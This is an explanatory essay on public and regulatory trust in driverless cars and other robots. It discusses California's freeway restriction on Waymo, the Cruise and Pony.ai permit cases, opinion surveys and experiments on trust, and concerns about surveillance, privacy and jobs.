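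To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions. The DMV has not announced a timetable or a required number of tests. The failed return in July is a reason to want more than a description of new software. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, they would need to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any. Waymo could collect many of these encounters in simulation or with specialists at the wheel, if the closures were as varied and badly marked as real ones.

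### Could the ban cause more injuries than it prevents?

If driverless cars crash less, taking them off a road may put people in greater danger. Someone who wants to reach the airport quickly might switch from a Waymo to a taxi with a tired human driver. A regulator who sees only the incidents that make the news could easily overlook this serious objection.

Its strength depends on a few quantities. Suppose that without a ban, the cars would enter *n* closures a month, and each entry has a probability *q* of injuring someone. The ban moves *m* million miles of freeway travel a month to human drivers, who cause *h* injuries per million miles where Waymo would cause *w*. The ban then prevents more injuries than it causes if

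*n* × *q* > *m* × (*h* − *w*).

Eleven incidents in 40 days make *n* about 8 a month. Kalra and Paddock's figures put *h* at about 0.77 for American roads in general, so if Waymo really is 82% better, *h* − *w* is about 0.63. If riders switch a million miles a month to human drivers, the ban is worthwhile if at least one entry in 13 would injure somebody. If they switch five million miles, about two in five entries would have to injure somebody, which seems too high for incidents that have so far injured nobody.

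The true threshold is probably lower than either figure. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so riders who switch to a human driver take on less extra risk than this calculation assumes. Many will not switch at all, because they can take a slower Waymo route on ordinary streets. There is also little evidence that Waymo's advantage extends to freeways. And hitting a pedestrian at freeway speed is likely to cause far worse harm than the average injury crash.

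The people at risk are different, too. Riders can choose between a Waymo and a human driver, and they get a ride in return for the risk, while road workers get nothing from the taxi and rely on cones and signs to keep traffic away from them. It is reasonable to limit the danger to the workers before adding up the benefits to everyone else, as it was for the guest's child on the kitchen floor.

The objection is much stronger against a ban on the whole service. Suspending Waymo's permit would have taken its cars off the city streets where their record is best. By September 2025 they were making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly. The power to narrow a permit protects riders as well as road workers, because a regulator that can only shut down the whole service will either restrict too much or delay acting.

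### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

California faced that choice in 2023 with Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. In August, the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise run a commercial service around the clock in San Francisco. Within days, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles could not order a partial restriction, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

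On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally safe after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. It considered the cars unsafe and said that the company had misrepresented what happened. According to the California State Assembly, the complaint was that Cruise had paused the video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise denied withholding the footage. A law firm it hired reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show officials the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation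 and agreed to a $500,000 fine. It never regained permission to run without drivers, and General Motors closed the taxi service.

The DMV had acted against one other company before that. In 2021, it withdrew a permit from Pony.ai after a rounding error shut down a test car's software and the car hit a central divider and a road sign. Federal investigators found that the company had corrected the code immediately.

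| Company | What the car did | What officials said about the company | What happened to its permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, 2021 | Hit a divider and a sign | It fixed the fault promptly | Withdrawn, then restored by late 2022 with a safety driver required |
| Cruise, 2023 | Dragged an injured pedestrian | It misrepresented the crash | Suspended and never restored for driverless cars |
| Waymo, 2026 | Repeatedly entered closed lanes | Its earlier corrections had not worked | Barred from freeways only |

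Three cases cannot prove that candour explains the different outcomes. Cruise's car seriously injured someone and Waymo's did not, and the DMV had no power to order a partial restriction until 2026. Pony.ai also had a second suspension, over its test drivers, before it left California. But regulators have good reason to penalise dishonesty more heavily than a software fault. A regulator can keep a car with a known weakness off the roads where the weakness matters. If a company hides what happened in one crash, the regulator has reason to doubt its reports about every road, including those where its cars did well.

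An honest company can still run a dangerous car. Waymo's recall filings are not evidence of the kind of goodwill that Baier had in mind, because the law requires them. But officials can use the facts in them to check the company's public statements, and that is most of what legal trust needs.

California now requires companies that test driverless cars to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision for three years. These data would help investigators establish why a car hit someone. The rule would not have settled the dispute over Cruise, because the dragging came after the collision and the rule does not say how long a car must keep recording afterwards.

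## Does evidence win public trust, and for which uses of robots?

California still lets Waymo's cars run on city streets, where their record is strong, but most Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. The public may underrate good evidence, or people may be weighing things that crash statistics do not measure, such as jobs and privacy. Opinion surveys and a few experiments give some idea of which explanation is right.

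### What people say about driverless cars

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, describe a larger academic survey, the Transportation Heartbeat of America, which reached 8,567 adults in February and March.

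Two other American surveys come from organisations with ties to the car business. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that the motoring club AAA interviewed more than 1,000 drivers in January 2025 and found 61% nervous about riding in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66% a year earlier. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* adds that 13% would trust one, up from 9%. The other survey, *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), comes from JD Power, a market research firm that sells its services to carmakers and worked with a consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that carmakers and insurers support.

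In Britain, the polling company YouGov questioned Londoners for the city's government, which published the results as GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026).

| Survey | Who and when | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| Transportation Heartbeat of America | 8,567 US adults, February–March 2026 | Comfort riding alone in one | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
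| AAA | Over 1,000 US drivers, January 2025 | Trust or fear about riding in one | 13% trust, 61% fear |
| JD Power | 2,898 US vehicle owners, April 2026 | Index of comfort and intention to buy | 39 out of 100 |
| GLA | 1,053 London adults, June 2026 | Support "in principle" for driverless taxis in London | 29% support, 42% oppose |

The Pew and Heartbeat surveys agree closely when both figures include people who were only "somewhat" comfortable. Heartbeat's 25% already includes them, and adding them to Pew's 7% gives 23%.

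Opinion varies more between countries. Ipsos (2026) found that across 31 countries, 36% of people would feel safe in a self-driving car and 36% would feel unsafe. In Asia Pacific, 45% would feel safe.

Most of these questions measure people's willingness to ride in driverless cars, which differs from their willingness to allow the cars on their streets. Someone who never takes taxis might have no objection to driverless ones. Only the London poll directly measured social trust, the public's willingness to accept a use case.

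Learning more about self-driving cars has not made Americans more confident in them. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, but J.D. Power's confidence index stayed at 39, the same as in 2022, according to its *Mobility Confidence Index Study* (2024). WSU's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* describes a smaller survey of 323 American adults, in which trust mattered more than knowledge to how risky people thought the cars were. Neither result shows that people would ignore a good safety record, because people can know what "fully automated" means without knowing how often the cars crash.

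### Do rides create trust?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In the Heartbeat survey, 72% of past riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Pew found 40% against 5%, counting only those who were extremely or very comfortable.

However, people who already trust the cars are more likely to choose to ride. The Heartbeat figures show how strong this effect would have to be to explain the whole gap. About 7% of adults had ridden, so the survey implies roughly the following for every 1,000 adults.

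| | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable riding alone | 50 | 195 |
| Not comfortable | 20 | 735 |

About 20% of the comfortable people had ridden, compared with 2.6% of the rest. Even if riding changed nobody's mind, this gap would appear if comfortable people were nearly eight times as likely to take a ride. A difference that large is plausible, since adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education.

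Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier studies compared people's views before and after a ride without a control group, and so could not rule out other causes. In *Creating inclusive mobility systems*, they randomly assigned 799 German residents either to watch an online simulation of a drive in a self-driving car or to see only a picture of the car's display. The simulation lasted about three minutes, was shown from the passenger's point of view, and included a construction site and a motorway exit. It significantly increased people's trust in self-driving cars and their intention to use them, and the increase in intention was greater among older people.

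Exposure therefore probably does raise trust, at least for the few minutes until people answer the questionnaire, but it provides little evidence of safety. The simulated drive was only a video, so it could not show how often a real car crashes. Even a real five-mile ride without a crash gives a passenger almost no evidence of safety, because human drivers average hundreds of thousands of miles between reported crashes and a dangerous car could give just as smooth a ride.

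### How much safer do people want machines to be?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* and found that they wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The researchers inferred this figure by comparing two halves of the sample, one asked about risks from human drivers and the other about risks from self-driving cars, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. For each half, they calculated how rare a death had to be for a given share of participants to accept it.

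Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea. Half of the respondents would accept 10 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, but only 2.2 from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.5. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, the ratios were as follows.

| How many times as safe | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
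| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

These answers are a poor guide to what people will put up with. South Korea's actual road death rate was 85 per million, more than eight times what half the Korean respondents said they would accept from human drivers, yet Koreans kept driving. People also find it hard to tell very small risks apart, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Americans seem just as demanding, partly because they think so highly of their own driving. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a national sample how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The typical respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves as safer drivers tended to require a safer car.

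Some of that confidence may be justified, because a few very dangerous drivers raise the average accident rate, so most drivers are safer than average. But Shariff and colleagues also asked people to rank themselves against other drivers. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half of a ranking, and people still rated themselves too highly.

A driver who believes they have a third as many accidents as the average person is consistent in refusing a car that is only 10% safer than average. Their mistake is overestimating their own driving, so better evidence about the car will not correct it. In a third study, Shariff and colleagues tried to correct people's view of their own driving and found the bias hard to correct.

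Bias against machines played a smaller part. Another group answered the same question about a human driver for a ride-hailing company. They were significantly more willing to accept the human than the first group was to accept the machine, but only at the higher safety levels, 75% or 90% fewer accidents than average. Much of what looks like distrust of robots may therefore be reluctance to let anyone else drive.

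### Statistics, certificates and endorsements

Telling people that a car is safer seems to increase their trust in it. Liu and colleagues asked 273 Korean students to imagine a taxi as safe as the average human driver. Some read that it had a driver and others that it drove itself. A separate group of 120 read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe.

| Average rating from 1 to 10 | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
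|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Fear and dread | 3.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

A fivefold improvement in safety raised trust by about 0.9 points, to roughly the level of trust in the human driver. Fear fell too, but stayed well above fear of the human driver. The comparison is only suggestive, because the last group was younger and answered a later survey. The students also had no reason to doubt what they read, whereas a company that advertises its own crash record has to persuade people to believe it.

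An experiment in *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022) tried to create high or low trust by giving people good or bad news about driverless cars. The bad news included the statistic that driverless cars had 0.36 injuries per crash, compared with 0.25 for human drivers. The good news was that the cars had the potential to remove human error. Because the experiment compared a promise with a statistic, it cannot show how people respond to a good safety record. A better-designed test may be coming. Andor (2024), in *Risk Perception of Autonomous Driving*, registered a plan to give two groups of 1,000 Germans different information about the risks and compare them with 1,000 who received none, but the registration contains no results.

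Most evidence on how certificates affect trust comes from digital products rather than robots. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of investment software, reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. Seals of approval increased trust in online shops, but two other studies found that labels had no effect, in one case perhaps because people did not know what the label meant. Another study found that labels increased trust in less trustworthy systems but had no further effect once a system was trustworthy enough. If the same is true of robots, a certificate would increase trust most in the least trustworthy robots that receive one.

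The closest test of expert endorsement with a robot is the small study by Weerawardhana and colleagues described earlier. People in it were somewhat more willing to hand over their identity card if a specialist had sent the robot, but the robot was imaginary.

This evidence is thin. None of these experiments showed people the crash record of a real fleet, or a certificate that a real robot had earned, and then measured whether they relied on the robots more. It is too early to say that such records and certificates fail to persuade the public, because researchers have barely tested their effect.

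### Why the use case matters

People's trust in the same technology depends on what it is used for. In JD Power's survey, 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% to transport children. It is sensible to trust the vehicle less with children, because a failure could do more harm.

Acceptance also depends on whether people are customers or bystanders. Having self-driving trucks deliver goods was the most popular idea in the survey, scoring 46 out of 100 for comfort, but only 16% of people were comfortable sharing the road with one. A survey that asked only about deliveries would have missed the objection from other drivers.

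Comparisons that include robots other than vehicles are older. In 2012, the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey asked about 27,000 people in the EU where robots should have priority and where governments should ban them. Half chose manufacturing as a priority, and 60% wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people. About 27% wanted to ban them from healthcare. Most respondents had little experience of robots, and the question covered everything from a lifting arm to a robot that looks after children, so the figures reflect attitudes to the idea of robot care more than to any product.

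The psychologists Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel compared Eurobarometer surveys from 2012 to 2017 and found that Europeans had become more wary of robots, especially at work. Robots in a warehouse affect workers through their pace as well as their safety, so workers may object to them even where introducing them looks easy because the public stays outside and the employer can train everyone inside. Customers' satisfaction with their deliveries does not show that the workers accept the robots.

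Americans gave similar answers about care and hospitals. In a 2017 Pew survey, 59% said they would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative. Nearly half said they would feel better about the idea if a human operator could monitor the robot remotely. In a 2022 Pew survey, 59% said they would not want an AI-based robot to take part in their own surgery. Few patients object to a cart that carries clean sheets, so a question about whether people accept "hospital robots" would be too broad to be useful, as would a question about whether they trust robots in general.

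### The robot dog that New York sent back

In 2020, the New York Police Department leased a four-legged robot from the manufacturer Boston Dynamics and named it Digidog. Officers could send it into a building where a suspect might be armed while they stayed outside and watched through its cameras. In early 2021, videos showed it at a home invasion in the Bronx and later at a public housing block in Manhattan.

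Critics said the police were testing surveillance equipment on poor, mostly non-white neighbourhoods and that the city should spend the money on other services. The department ended the $94,000 lease that April, months early. A senior police official told *The New York Times* that the robot had become a target in arguments about race and surveillance. The mayor's spokesman called the robot "creepy" and "alienating".

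The critics objected mainly to surveillance, rather than to the robot falling downstairs or giving officers bad information. Proof that it worked perfectly would, if anything, have worried them more, since a better surveillance machine can watch more people. A public log of where the police sent the robot, what it filmed and who saw the recordings could have answered part of their case by letting residents check whether it watched some neighbourhoods more than others.

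In 2023, two years after the robot's withdrawal, the city announced under a new mayor that it would spend about $750,000 on two of the robots. New Yorkers had probably not changed their minds that much in that time. A deployment can begin or end because of who holds office, so neither decision reliably measures public trust.

### What proof of safety leaves out

The police robot is an extreme case, but safe robots in other places can also face reasonable objections.

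Job loss is the most obvious concern. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 American adults. About 85% expected driverless cars to cause job losses, about 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor, and only 6% expected them to narrow it. Early use gives some support to the worry that richer people will benefit more. In the Heartbeat survey, 12.6% of people in the richest households had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 3.4% in the poorest, although everyone near the cars bears some of the risk.

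Privacy can be a problem even when the owner has agreed to be filmed. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* revealed that contractors had shared pictures taken by test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet and one of a child. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the testers had signed agreements to send it video, but the child could hardly have given the same consent. Certifying the robot's brushes and battery would not have prevented the pictures from being shared.

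In care, people also worry about losing human company. Most Americans in Pew's 2017 survey expected robot caregivers to leave older people more isolated. A lifting robot that never drops anyone could still harm a resident if the home used it to cut the only visits she looked forward to. It might also protect her dignity, because some people would rather have a machine help them in the bathroom than a stranger or their own son. A care home could check for both effects by asking its residents and recording how much time staff spend with them before and after the robot arrives.

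Consent is harder to get from bystanders, because a company cannot ask every pedestrian for permission. A sign on the robot gives notice, but someone who has to walk past it to get home has not consented by doing so. Giving each person a veto would keep robots off every street. The practical alternative is to decide collectively, and about three-quarters of Americans in the Heartbeat survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. A majority can still impose risks on a minority, as bus passengers might do to cyclists, so a vote is fairer when there are also limits on the harm a robot may cause and an easy way to complain.

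Bystanders do not always object more than users. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than drivers did, possibly because human drivers already endanger them.

### Does the public underrate the evidence?

The case that evidence wins trust is fairly strong for people deciding whether to ride. They overrate their own driving, and they trust a self-driving taxi less than a human driver with the same record. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers on that measure, which is more than the Korean or Chinese participants demanded. If people believed the figure and cared only about injuries, many more should be willing to ride.

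But survey respondents were not told the figure, so the results cannot show that people heard it and ignored it. The figure also would not address the public's most specific worry. When Londoners picked up to three concerns from a list, 48% chose how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations, more than chose any other concern. In JD Power's survey, 58% of Americans were concerned about emergencies. Waymo's cars later entered closed freeway lanes and mishandled police signals, so these people had identified a real weakness that a good average can hide.

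Contrasting driverless cars with bad human drivers may not help either. Rafe and Das analysed another Pew survey and found that people who worried about dangerous driving in their area rated AI driving slightly higher for that reason. They also tended to be less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their rating by about as much. The study was not an experiment, but it gives advertisers little reason to expect that frightening people about human drivers will make them favour driverless cars.

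The evidence that people weigh concerns other than safety is mixed. Only 25% of Londoners chose job losses as a concern and 7% chose privacy, far fewer than chose safety. Yet Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that job losses are British people's greatest fear, which suggests that the answer depends on how pollsters ask. In the analysis KPBS describes, people with more education and income were more likely to expect job losses and inequality, but also more willing to ride. They evidently did not see these social harms as a reason to avoid riding, though they could still want the government to limit the number of self-driving cars or retrain taxi drivers.

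Fear of crashes therefore seems to explain much of the reluctance to ride, while other concerns matter more to whether people will permit a robot and on what terms. Researchers could test this by showing one group an independently audited crash record, telling a second that taxi drivers are guaranteed retraining, giving a third both and giving a fourth neither. They would then ask everyone, as separate questions, whether they would ride and whether they would allow the service in their city.

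One result from the Heartbeat survey suggests that the two decisions differ. People who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport, but just as likely to want community oversight and a way to take manual control. If people wanted oversight only because the cars were unfamiliar, those who had ridden in them and liked them should have wanted it less.
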